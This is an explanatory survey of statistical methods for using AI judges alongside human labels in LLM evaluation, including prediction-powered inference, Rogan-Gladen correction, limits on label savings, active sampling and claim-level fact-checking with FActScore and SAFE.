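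In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divide the task into two steps. The judge first ranks all the candidates and shortlists the top few, using calibration data to make the list long enough to include the human favourite 90% of the time. It then picks a candidate from the shortlist, but only if that candidate's lead over the runner-up reaches a threshold calibrated for 90% accuracy when the favourite is on the list. Together the steps give a target of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

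In a test on summaries with ten candidates and GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the two-step method covered 70% of items and met the target in 96.8% of splits. A one-step method with the same confidence score covered 56% of items and met the target in 76.4% of splits. A cascade of three models using the two-step method covered 81% of items.

The size of this advantage is doubtful because some of the published figures are inconsistent. For the smallest judge on Chatbot Arena, Li and colleagues report that the one-step method averaged 74% agreement, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points across splits, but reached 81% in 47.6% of them. With that average and spread, it could have reached 81% in at most about 13% of splits, even allowing for rounding. The one-step method's failures are also surprising in theory, because fixed-sequence testing limits the chance of accepting a bad threshold even when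 confidence is poorly ordered. Poor ordering should mainly reduce coverage. The two-step guarantee needs the extra assumption that the shortlist does not miss the human favourite more often on items where the judge is confident.

### Counting every human label

Coverage overstates how much human labelling these methods save because it leaves out the calibration labels. At the cascade's 63.2% coverage on ChatArena, people would need to label 3,680 of 10,000 new items plus 500 for calibration, 58% fewer than if they labelled every new item. With 1,000 new items, they would need to label 868 in total, only 13% fewer. Below about 800 new items, labelling everything by hand would take fewer labels.

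In *Careful Judge*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) count every human label, whether it is used for training, calibration or decisions. Their method, CARE, also uses each label more than once. When a person reviews an item, CARE records how their answer differs from the AI's and adjusts the AI's verdicts on similar items. For example, if an AI model misjudges a pedestrian's intention at one junction, a correction there can improve its judgement at similar junctions. The same label then helps to recalibrate the threshold, with weights that correct for people seeing an unrepresentative selection of items.

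On four datasets covering language, vision, driving and robotics, CARE needed 25–81% fewer human labels than the methods it was compared with. Its guarantee, unlike the cascade's, limits the error rate over all decisions, including those made by people. It assumes that people are always right, so if they handle half the items, a 10% limit on all decisions permits errors on 20% of the items the AI decides. This is a strong assumption for judging AI outputs, since raters often make mistakes, as they did in the Gemini fact-checking study.

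The number of labels an organisation needs before it can trust an AI system depends on how good the system is. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied systems in which one model writes an answer, another scores it, and the first tries again if the score is too low. Before deployment, experts check a sample of the answers that pass. The method then tests every combination of score threshold and number of attempts. A stricter threshold doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors, so the method uses the Holm correction, which is less conservative than Bonferroni.

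On questions about financial reports, with a 5% limit on errors, the share of tasks the system could handle alone rose from 2.50% to 24.17% as expert checks accumulated. The error rate among released answers stayed around 1.20%, well within the limit, but experts still had to do about three-quarters of the tasks.

The number of checks depends mainly on the quality margin, which is the gap between the permitted error rate α and the system's true error rate e. Random variation in an observed error rate shrinks with the square root of the number of checks. Detecting a gap half as large therefore takes about four times as many:

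checks needed ≈ C / (α − e)²,

where C depends mostly on α and the required confidence. Suppose the limit is 10%, and the evaluator wants a 90% chance of approving a good system and at most a 10% chance of approving one at or above the limit. A standard approximation gives about 300 checks if the true error rate is 6%, 1,300 if it is 8% and 5,600 if it is 9%. Cho and Sun prove that their method is rate-optimal, meaning that no other method's requirement can grow more slowly as the margin shrinks. An organisation with a system barely better than its limit may find it cheaper to improve the system than to certify it.

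### When the price of human time changes

All of these methods aim for a fixed error rate, but the value of a human judgement also depends on its price, which can change from day to day. A specialist's time costs more when the clinic is full. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, treat the price as an input that the user can change without retraining anything. For each case, their policy chooses the option with the lowest expected total:

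total cost = cost of errors + price of human input, if any.

The options include using the AI's answer and asking a person. If a person is asked, the policy also determines what they are shown, since seeing the AI's answer can change theirs. The invented figures below are the chances of an error on two medical scans.

| | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist shown the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
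| First scan | 20% | 12% | 15% |
| Second scan | 5% | 12% | 4% |

Suppose an error costs 1,000 dollars. If a radiologist costs 5 dollars per scan, the policy sends both scans to the radiologist, hiding the AI's answer on the first and showing it on the second. At 50 dollars per scan, the policy sends only the first, because having the radiologist read the second would reduce the expected cost of errors by only 10 dollars. At 100 dollars, the AI decides both.

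To make these choices, the policy needs data on how people respond to each way of presenting the AI's answer. Gao and colleagues tested the policy on recorded decisions by radiologists who worked with AI, on house-price predictions, and on a classification task with simulated people whose behaviour was fitted to real data. Across the three tests, it did about as well as the alternatives they tried, or better.

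## Estimating a model's score from few human labels and many AI labels

To compare two models or publish a benchmark result, a developer often needs only one number, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly. Wrong verdicts on individual answers then matter only through their effect on that number.

Averaging the verdicts of a judge that passes on uncertain items to someone else can give the wrong score for a model, even if the judge's errors are bounded. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that whether a judge abstains may be related to how well the model did. If the judge mostly skips wrong answers, the average over the rest is too high. The usual alternative is to have the AI judge label every answer, have people label a small random sample, and use the sample to correct the judge's average.

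### Why the judge's own average is wrong

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly. An AI judge passes 90% of its right answers (the judge's sensitivity, s) and 20% of its wrong ones (the false-positive rate, α). Out of 100 answers, the judge passes 63 of the 70 right ones and 6 of the 30 wrong ones, 69 in total. If θ is the true accuracy, the judge's pass rate is

p = sθ + α(1 − θ).

The result is close to 70% only because the 7 wrongly rejected answers nearly cancel the 6 wrongly accepted ones. With the same error rates, a model that is right 90% of the time would score 83%, and one that is right half the time would score 55%, so a real gap of 40 points shows up as 28. Collecting more AI labels makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

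A judge's error rates can also differ between models, which can change the models' ranking. Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, as the answer key. GPT-4 was right on 84% of the questions. They then scored Claude Sonnet and several imaginary versions of it, made by correcting some of its mistakes, and the resulting ranking was badly out of order. When Claude and GPT-4 shared a wrong answer, the version with the corrected answer lost credit for that question. In general, a judge that agrees with people on 90% of items can misstate a model's score by up to 10 percentage points in either direction.

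### Two corrections

Prediction-powered inference estimates the judge's mean error on the human-labelled sample and subtracts it:

estimate = judge's average on all answers − (judge's average on the sample − human average on the sample).

Suppose people label 100 answers from the model above and, by bad luck, only 66 are right. The judge passes 59 of those and 7 of the 34 wrong ones, for a total of 66. Its mean error on the sample is therefore zero, so the estimate is the judge's pass rate on all answers, 69%.

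Rearranging the formula shows why this helps:

estimate = human average + w × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the sample),

with w equal to 1. The judge passes 69% of all answers but only 66% of these, which suggests that the sample was harder than usual. The correction therefore adds three points to the human average.

The weight w doesn't have to be 1. The gap in brackets is zero on average, so any weight fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate. Part of the gap reflects luck in the judge's errors rather than a hard sample, so it is usually better to add less than the full gap. With unlimited AI labels, the best weight is the covariance between human and AI labels divided by the variance of the AI labels:

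w = θ(1 − θ)(s − α) / (p(1 − p)) = 0.147 / 0.2139 ≈ 0.69.

The Rogan-Gladen correction takes another route. Rogan and Gladen devised it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the equation for the judge's pass rate:

θ = (p − α) / (s − α).

In the sample, the judge's sensitivity s is 59/66, or 0.894, and its false-positive rate α is 7/34, or 0.206. The estimate is (0.69 − 0.206) / (0.894 − 0.206), or 70.4%. With a random sample like this one, the estimate is again the human average plus a multiple of the gap, but the multiple is now 1/(s − α), or 1.45.

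The last column of the table shows how many human labels an evaluator without an AI judge would need for the same precision. It uses the true error rates and assumes unlimited AI labels.

| Method | Weight on the gap | Estimate from this sample | Value of 100 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 66.0% | 100 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 0.69 | 68.1% | 193 |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 1 | 69.0% | 162 |
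| Rogan-Gladen, same sample | 1.45 | 70.4% | 93 |

These values come from comparing variances. A single human label has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Plain prediction-powered inference replaces this with the variance of the difference between the human and AI labels. The two labels differ on 13% of answers, and their average difference is one percentage point, so the variance is 0.13 − 0.01², or 0.1299. Dividing 0.21 by 0.1299 gives 1.62.

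Rogan-Gladen comes closest to 70% in this sample because the judge's error rates happened to be almost exactly typical. Over many samples, it is the least precise of the four. It attributes the whole gap to a hard sample and scales the gap up, which magnifies any chance variation in the judge's errors.

Rogan-Gladen also wastes evidence, because it uses the human labels only as information about the judge and leaves out the direct finding that people judged 66% of the answers right. That finding is worth 100 labels, and the information about the judge is worth about 93 more. Prediction-powered inference with the best weight uses both, so it is worth about 193 labels.

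An evaluator can improve Rogan-Gladen slightly by choosing how many right and wrong answers to use for calibration. The best split here is about 64 right and 36 wrong, which makes 100 labels worth about 95. But people have to check answers to find the wrong ones, and when 30% are wrong, finding 36 takes about 120 labels.

### How the corrections perform on real data

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that plain prediction-powered inference always has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. With the best weight, prediction-powered inference is as precise as any standard method can be for right-or-wrong labels. For ratings on a scale, such as 1 to 5, a single weight may not be enough, and estimating the average human score separately for each AI rating can work better.

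They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two chatbots. They estimated how often users preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using human votes on a tenth of the comparisons and verdicts from an AI judge, either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2, on the rest. In three of the six combinations of model and judge, the 90% confidence interval around the judge's raw average never contained the true win rate. Rogan-Gladen intervals did, but they were almost useless because they were 76 to 96 points wide. Prediction-powered intervals with the best weight were 27 to 30 points wide.

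Even that is no better than ignoring the judge, because a standard 90% interval from the samples' 41 to 49 human votes alone is at most about 26 points wide. These judges predicted users' choices poorly, with sensitivity exceeding the false-positive rate by only 0.14 to 0.46. At those values, the best weighting should add at most about a quarter to the value of each human label.

A better AI judge can make a small human-labelled sample more useful. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) estimated how many of a shopping search engine's top four results were relevant. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 searches to 30 human-labelled ones cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, which would otherwise have taken about 48 human labels. The AI verdicts cost 946 dollars, or about 50 dollars for each human label saved. Using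 only 3,000 AI-labelled searches gave almost the same precision and, at the same price per search, would cost between 2 and 3 dollars for each human label saved. Fewer AI labels were enough because, once the judge's average is precise, the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample.

Divekar used 100 human labels to rank three versions of a live search system, and a later test on customers produced the same order. A random guess had a one-in-six chance of matching that order, so this is modest evidence. The AI judge's uncorrected averages were too similar to separate the versions.

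When human labels are very scarce, a little bias may be worth accepting. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels, so that a few odd labels can't produce an extreme result. This method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all items alike. Fitting separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were fewest.

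### The factor-of-two limit

The value of a human label under the best weighting depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels:

value of a human label ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²).

In the worked example ρ² is 0.48, which gives 1.93. Dorner and colleagues proved that when the human sample is random and the labels are right-or-wrong, no unbiased method can do better, however many AI labels it uses.

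Their main theorem applies this to new models that may be better than any available judge. If the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, then ρ² is at most 0.5. Adding the judge's labels can then at most double the effective number of human labels, which is why the paper is subtitled "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data".

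Consider a model that is right on 90 answers out of 100 and a judge that is also right on 90. At best, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and makes its 10 errors by rejecting right ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, ρ² is 0.44, and 100 human labels combined with the judge's labels are as informative as 180 human labels alone. At worst, the judge passes every answer, which adds no information even though it agrees with the true labels 90% of the time.

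The premise fails when judging is much easier than answering, when developers have trained a specialised judge on plenty of data, or when the evaluated model is weak. For these cases, Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε below 1, each human label under prediction-powered inference can be worth up to 2/ε human labels used without the judge. In the worked example, the judge is right on 87% of answers and the model on only 70%. That is 13 judge errors for every 30 model errors, so the limit is 4.6, but the actual value is 1.93. Using a judge that is more accurate than the model can save more than half the human labels, but often saves less than that.

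The premise also rarely holds for win rates. Two equally good models each win half of their comparisons, however capable they are, and a useful judge agrees with people more than half the time. The savings can still be small. At a win rate of 50%, with errors equally common in both directions, the judge must agree with people more than 85% of the time before one human label used with the AI labels is worth more than two human labels used alone.

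In tests with models from 2024, the best possible value stayed below two on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons judged by GPT-4. On MMLU, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the value somewhat, to slightly above two in one further case. Both judges and the models they evaluate are far better today, but the theorem depends only on how the two compare. It applies equally when crowdworkers stand in for experts.

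### Choosing which answers people should label

The limit assumes that people label a random sample. An evaluator may do better by sending them the answers on which the judge is likely to be wrong, as long as the estimate takes this into account. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, give every answer some chance π of going to a person and count each answer as

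judge's score + (human score − judge's score) / π,

leaving out the second term if nobody labels the answer. A correction on an answer that had a 10% chance of a human label counts ten times, because it also represents similar answers that people didn't see. This keeps the average unbiased even though the human sample is unrepresentative.

If every answer has the same chance, the cheapest choice is

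π = √( (cost of an AI label / cost of a human label) × m / (v − m) ),

where v is the variance of the human scores and m is the mean squared difference between human and AI scores. In the worked example, v is 0.21 and m is 0.13. If a human label costs 2 dollars and an AI label 2 cents, people should label about 13% of the answers. The evaluation then costs 72% as much as an equally precise one with human labels only. If m is close to v or above it, the judge is no help and people should label everything.

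The chance of sending an answer to a person can also vary from answer to answer. The best policy makes it proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error, and always sends the most uncertain answers to people. Suppose half the answers are easy and half are hard, and the judge is wrong on 1% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones. Its average error is still 13%, but a hard answer should be five times as likely as an easy one to go to a person, at about 18% compared with 3.5%. Varying the chance this way lowers the cost from 72% to 51% of the human-only cost.

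This policy depends on predicting where the judge is likely to be wrong. If an evaluator mistakes hard answers for easy ones, each error that people happen to find among those answers counts about 28 times, and the estimate becomes erratic.

Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena. With settings taken from comparisons between other models, their method needed about 40% of the usual budget to reach a typical error of 5 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash, asked ten times per comparison, stood in for the human raters, and the AI judge was a small model trained to imitate it, so the two probably agreed more than a person and an AI judge would. Using the judge's uncertainty to choose which comparisons Gemini rated was little better than choosing at random, except on a subset that contained only the most and least certain comparisons. Uncertainty also helped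 little on a question-answering dataset with human labels. An ideal policy based on the judge's actual errors would often have saved much more.

A new evaluation also has a cold-start problem, because the evaluator has to learn the judge's error rate before choosing π. One solution is to have people label the first 200 answers, but the savings begin only after those labels, so a small evaluation gains little.

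Public leaderboards face a related problem because they choose which models to compare next based on earlier votes. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) extend the same kind of weighting to this setting in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. In synthetic experiments, their method reduced evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision. They also prove that, unless the judge is perfect, some comparisons must always be random. If a platform stopped comparing a pair of models, it could not correct the judge's errors on that pair.

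### How often a judge saves human labels

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, measured how many pairs of models allow any saving under the Rogan-Gladen approach. Eight models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and each judged the answers of the other seven, giving 56 pairs of judge and evaluated model. They repeated the test with eight models on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images.

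Using a judge required fewer human labels than checking a random sample of answers in only 6 of the 56 judge-model pairs on MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro. A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5, but calibrating it took four times as many human labels as it replaced. GPT-5.5 was only slightly more accurate, at 89%, when judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, but this was the best pair, and each calibration label replaced 1.45 ordinary ones. A judge's usefulness depends on the difference between its sensitivity and its false-positive rate. On MMMU-Pro, for example, GPT-5.5 passed 84% of right answers but also 40% of wrong ones.

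AI labels cost money too. Choi and colleagues show that judging is cheaper overall only if

(√A + √(D × cost of an AI label / cost of a human label))² < θ(1 − θ),

where A and D measure the uncertainty that remains per human and per AI label:

A = (θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(α(1 − α)))² / (s − α)²

D = p(1 − p) / (s − α)².

The required precision doesn't appear in the condition, so the size of the evaluation doesn't change which method is cheaper. In the worked example, A is 0.222, which is above θ(1 − θ) at 0.21, so using the judge would not save money even if its labels were free. For the six pairs that did save labels, the judge also saved money only if a human label cost more than roughly $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 or $21.55, depending on the pair.

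These results are optimistic in one respect, because they leave out the work of finding enough wrong answers for calibration. But they understate how useful AI judges are in general, since Rogan-Gladen discards the direct evidence in the human labels. The judge in the worked example fails this test, yet prediction-powered inference still makes 100 human labels worth 193. By the same arithmetic, if Rogan-Gladen makes 100 labels worth at most 25, as with Claude Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5, the best weighting makes them worth at most 125. For the 50 pairs on MMLU-Pro that saved no labels, and for every pair on MMMU-Pro, the best weighting makes them worth at most 200. So for nearly all the measured pairs, adding AI labels at most doubles what the human labels are worth, whether or not the pair meets the theorem's premise.

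### Using confidence without trusting it

An evaluator can also get a more precise estimate from the same number of human labels without using an AI judge. Choi and colleagues group a model's answers by its stated confidence, have people check a random sample from each group, and weight each group's accuracy by its size. The grouping helps as long as accuracy differs between groups. The confidence doesn't have to be calibrated. If a model is 95% confident in a group of answers but only 80% are right, the human labels will show 80%. This matters because stated confidence can be far off, and for one model on MMMU-Pro it exceeded accuracy by almost 60 points.

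Grouping answers can reduce or increase the error, depending on how the evaluator divides the labels among the groups. GPT-5.5 was right on 80.5% of MMLU-Pro questions. In repeated simulations with 200 labels, dividing them in proportion to group size gave a typical error of 2.46 points. A simple random sample of 200 would give about 2.8 points, so the grouped labels were as informative as roughly 250 randomly sampled ones. Giving every group the same number of labels raised the error to 4.56 points, worse than not grouping, because most answers fell into one group, which received too few labels. Dividing the labels with perfect knowledge of how much accuracy varied within each group gave an error of 2.41 points, only slightly better than dividing them by group size.

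The simulations used the benchmark's answer key as the human labels, so they don't account for human mistakes. The method saves less than a good AI judge can, but it needs no AI labels and no estimate of a judge's errors.

### Whether more judges can replace people

If one AI judge is unreliable, a large panel is unlikely to remove the need for human labels, because the extra judges add little independent evidence. The nine models in Kohli's study provided only about as much evidence as two independent judges. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on three language-inference tasks in which many people had labelled every item. When each verdict was counted as simply right or wrong, the 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes.

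By the formula used for Kohli's panel, this corresponds to an average correlation of 0.43 to 0.49 between judges' errors. As the panel grows, its effective size approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is now that correlation, so even an unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would count as only 2.0 to 2.3 votes.

The effective number is somewhat higher if the aim is to reproduce the distribution of people's answers, such as 60% for one label and 30% for another. On this measure, the panel did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people per item. Li and colleagues estimate that adding more judges of the same kind would raise this to at most 2.4 to 4.0. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two accurate but redundant models with weaker ones that make different mistakes raised the accuracy of the majority vote by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

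A panel's score estimate has the same weakness as a single judge's, because averaging does not remove the errors its members share. An evaluator can still treat the panel's vote as the label of a single, better judge and correct it with human labels. If using a panel raised ρ² in the worked example from 0.48 to 0.55, 100 human labels would be worth 222 instead of 193.

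## Checking long answers claim by claim

A person who can't judge a long or difficult output as a whole may still be able to judge its pieces. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses this idea in a training method called iterated amplification. A person breaks a hard question into subquestions, copies of the model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant in the next round. In the experiments a hand-written algorithm took the person's place, so they don't show whether people can split real questions well. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used human raters. The model summarised short passages of a novel, then summarised the summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Raters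 compared each summary only with the passage or summaries it was made from. Each label would have cost over 50 times as much if they had read the whole book. A few of the book summaries rivalled human ones, but mistakes built up from level to level, and the average summary was much worse than a person's.

Fact-checkers of AI models use the same idea. A chatbot's biography of someone may contain 30 or 40 claims, some true and some false, so a single verdict on the whole text is not very informative. Two pipelines set the pattern for checking such answers claim by claim. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first, and Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the second, SAFE (search-augmented factuality evaluator), in 2024.

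### From a sentence to a score

Suppose a model is asked to write about an invented architect, Ilse Norden, and writes, "She was born in Bergen in 1931, studied under Arne Vik, a keen sailor, and designed the city's first concert hall." The table shows SAFE's steps applied to this sentence, with invented search results.

| Claim after splitting | Self-contained version | Relevant? | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
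| She was born in Bergen | Ilse Norden was born in Bergen | Yes | Supported |
| She was born in 1931 | Ilse Norden was born in 1931 | Yes | Supported |
| She studied under Arne Vik | Ilse Norden studied under Arne Vik | Yes | Supported |
| Arne Vik was a keen sailor | (no change) | No | None |
| She designed the city's first concert hall | Ilse Norden designed Bergen's first concert hall | Yes | Not supported |

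A language model carries out every step. It rewrites the claims because a search for "she designed the city's first concert hall" would find nothing useful. For each relevant claim, it sends several queries to Google and decides whether the results support the claim.

FActScore has fewer steps and uses Wikipedia instead of the web. Its formula for one answer is

score = supported claims / all claims,

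and a model's score is the average over the prompts it doesn't decline. In the scores that Min and colleagues published for human labels, irrelevant claims count in the denominator, so the Norden sentence would get 3/5, or 60%. SAFE drops the claim about sailing, which gives 3/4, or 75%.

Both figures measure precision, and a model can raise its precision by writing only what it is sure of. Evaluations with SAFE therefore also reward the amount of correct information. If S is the number of supported claims, T the number of claims counted and K the number of supported claims that a good answer should contain, then

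precision P = S / T

recall R = the smaller of S / K and 1

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R).

With K set to 6, the Norden sentence has a recall of 0.5 and an F1@6 of 0.60. If the model added three more supported claims, precision would rise to 0.86, recall to 1 and F1@6 to 0.92. Supported claims beyond the sixth would raise precision but not recall.

### FActScore and its human annotators

Min and colleagues asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each biography into claims, and annotators corrected its work by splitting claims further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Other annotators then marked each claim as supported by Wikipedia, unsupported or irrelevant. This cost about $4 per biography, or 10 to 15 cents per claim.

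Two people labelled each biography in a tenth of the data. They agreed on 96% of claims in InstructGPT's biographies, 90% in ChatGPT's and 88% in those from Perplexity, a search-based system. About a fifth of their disagreements were plain mistakes. Most were about claims open to interpretation, such as whether someone who once produced a music video is "a producer".

To avoid the expense of human checking, Min and colleagues also built automatic versions, in which a language model uses passages from Wikipedia to judge whether a claim is true. The table compares two of them with the human scores. The first uses a small LLaMA model and accepts a claim only if it also passes a second check, based on how well Wikipedia's text predicts the claim's wording. The second uses ChatGPT alone.

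| Biographies by | Human score | LLaMA with second check | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 41.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 58.7% | 65.1% |
| Perplexity | 71.5% | 61.6% | 72.3% |

The paper's headline figure, an error below 2%, uses the best version for each system. None of the versions tested came within 5 points of the human score for all three systems, and an evaluator scoring a new model wouldn't know which version to pick. Both versions in the table ranked the three systems correctly, though.

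### Does SAFE beat people?

Wei and colleagues made a stronger claim for SAFE: that AI agents can be "superhuman" raters. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times. It was also about 20 times cheaper, at roughly 20 cents per answer compared with 4 dollars for human labels.

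With a sample of 100, the margin of error on SAFE's 76% is about 8 points, so SAFE was almost certainly right in most of the disagreements. If people were right whenever SAFE was wrong, SAFE's overall lead was 28% × (0.76 − 0.24), or about 15 points. Nobody adjudicated the 72% of claims on which the two agreed, so the number of errors they shared is unknown, and so is the accuracy of each. At most, SAFE was right on about 93% of claims and the annotators on about 79%. People were right and SAFE wrong on at most about 7% of claims, so even an oracle router could add no more than about 7 points to SAFE's accuracy.

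The choice of human baseline is a bigger problem. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies' claims, wrote on Twitter that "superhuman" here may just mean better than an underpaid crowdworker, and VentureBeat agreed that the fair comparison is with expert fact-checkers. These annotators were slightly more qualified than "crowdworker" suggests. Min and colleagues had collected the labels from freelancers who listed fact-checking among their skills, passed a two-hour test and earned 15 to 25 dollars an hour. But usually only one of them labelled each claim, with no colleague to catch mistakes.

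The annotators were also restricted to Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers who settled the disagreements searched the web. An annotator who followed the instructions would therefore be marked wrong on a true claim that Wikipedia omits. When Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 unsupported claims about little-known people, they found support for three. SAFE's result is good evidence that a cheap pipeline with web search can replace single annotators restricted to Wikipedia, but it doesn't show that the pipeline would beat an expert with the same search engine.

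Blinded experts are better judges of disagreements between an AI verifier and a dataset than the pipeline's developers are. For *DeepFact* (2026), experts reviewed cases where an AI verifier contradicted the labels in existing datasets. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions, they sided with the AI in 28 of 30 sampled disagreements, but they could use AI tools, which may have biased them towards the AI's view. On SciFact, which contains scientific claims, the verifier and the dataset disagreed 29 times. In 12 of those cases, the abstract supplied as evidence didn't support the dataset's label, and in 7 the experts weren't confident enough to decide. They sided with the AI in only 4 of the other 10. The same verifier can therefore look much better or worse than human labellers, depending on how carefully they worked.

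### How errors combine

Suppose an answer contains 20 claims and a judge has a 95% chance of being right about each. If its errors are independent, the chance that all 20 verdicts are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If errors cluster, for example because one bad web page misleads the judge about several claims, the judge will get every claim right in more answers.

The judge's errors affect the average score much less. If 16 of the 20 claims are true, the judge will on average accept 15.2 of them and 0.2 of the four false ones, giving a score of 77% instead of 80%. A single answer's score typically varies by about another 5 points in either direction, but averaging over 100 such answers reduces this random error to half a point. The 3-point bias remains, but a sample of human labels can correct it, as with any AI judge's average.

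A judge that makes more errors can still estimate the average score more accurately if its errors cancel out. Min and colleagues scored their automatic versions on finding unsupported claims, using the F1 measure, which balances missed claims against false alarms. On ChatGPT's biographies, the ChatGPT judge reached 80 and the LLaMA judge with its second check reached only 71. Yet the ChatGPT judge overstated the average score by 6.8 points, and the LLaMA judge by only 0.4. Most of the ChatGPT judge's errors were unsupported claims that it accepted, which pushed the score up. The LLaMA judge made more errors, but in both directions, so they largely cancelled out. A developer could therefore prefer the LLaMA judge for ranking models, but should prefer the ChatGPT judge for finding false sentences to delete.

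Errors on individual claims do the most damage when an answer passes only if every claim passes. A judge that wrongly rejects 5% of true claims would fail 64% of accurate 20-claim answers. To pass 95% of them, it would have to accept 99.7% of true claims. *DecMetrics* (2025) attributes a slight loss of accuracy after splitting to this all-or-nothing rule, since a minor claim that is hard to verify can cause a sound statement to be rejected. Using the same rule, *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed results for specialised fact-checkers, at two to four times the cost of checking each statement whole.

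### When splitting helps

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tested splitting texts into claims with judges of different strength. They compared checking a text whole with three ways of splitting it, two of which appear in the table below. FActScore's method splits text into the smallest possible facts. VeriScore's method extracts fewer claims and keeps only verifiable ones. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) filter claims this way because, they argue in *VERISCORE*, FActScore and SAFE wrongly assume that every claim is verifiable. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on supported texts and on unsupported texts, so guessing gives 50%.

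| Judge | Texts | Whole | VeriScore splitting | FActScore splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | Wikipedia claims | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| MiniCheck | Wikipedia claims | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| MiniCheck | ChatGPT answers | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ChatGPT answers | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

On short claims, all three ways of splitting lowered the score of the stronger judge, MiniCheck. The weaker one, AlignScore, gained about 2 points with FActScore's method but lost nearly 3 with VeriScore's. Splitting longer answers into a few well-chosen claims helped slightly, but splitting them into many tiny ones did not. Hu and colleagues argue that smaller claims are easier to judge, but each one adds a chance of a bad split or a bad search result, and a strong judge gains too little from the easier claims to make up for that. When they had GPT-4o look for faults in the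 split and then had the split redone, GPT-4o-mini's result with FActScore's method rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its result when checking the text whole. All these judges are weak by current standards, so if the pattern of stronger judges gaining less continues, today's models should gain even less from splitting short claims.

How finely to split an answer into claims may depend on the verifier that checks them. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that a verifier's confidence tracks its accuracy at different levels of splitting, and proposed using that confidence to decide how finely to split.

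Each small claim also needs its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised the F1 score on a set of rumours by about 6 points when the judge saw evidence matched to each part. When the judge saw the same evidence for every part, the gain disappeared, and on another dataset splitting lowered the score by almost 7 points. The parts must also be central to the claim being checked. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) reports that subquestions about side issues misled a model when it checked numerical claims.

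Splitting can also remove context that a claim needs. In Wu and colleagues' book project, a character in *Pride and Prejudice* asks for the heroine's hand, meaning a dance. The model saw only that passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes counting missing context as a fault only if adding it would change the verdict.

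Adding too much context causes the opposite problem. Suppose the splitter turns one of the Norden claims into "Ilse Norden, who designed Bergen's first concert hall, was born in 1931." The birth year is right, but the claim fails because the concert hall detail is wrong, so the same error counts twice. *Molecular Facts* (2024) found this problem in 1.7% to 9.6% of rewritten claims, which can mean several cases in one biography. DnDScore, a method described in *The Decomposition Tax* (2026), avoids the choice between too little context and too much by showing the judge each claim together with the text it came from.

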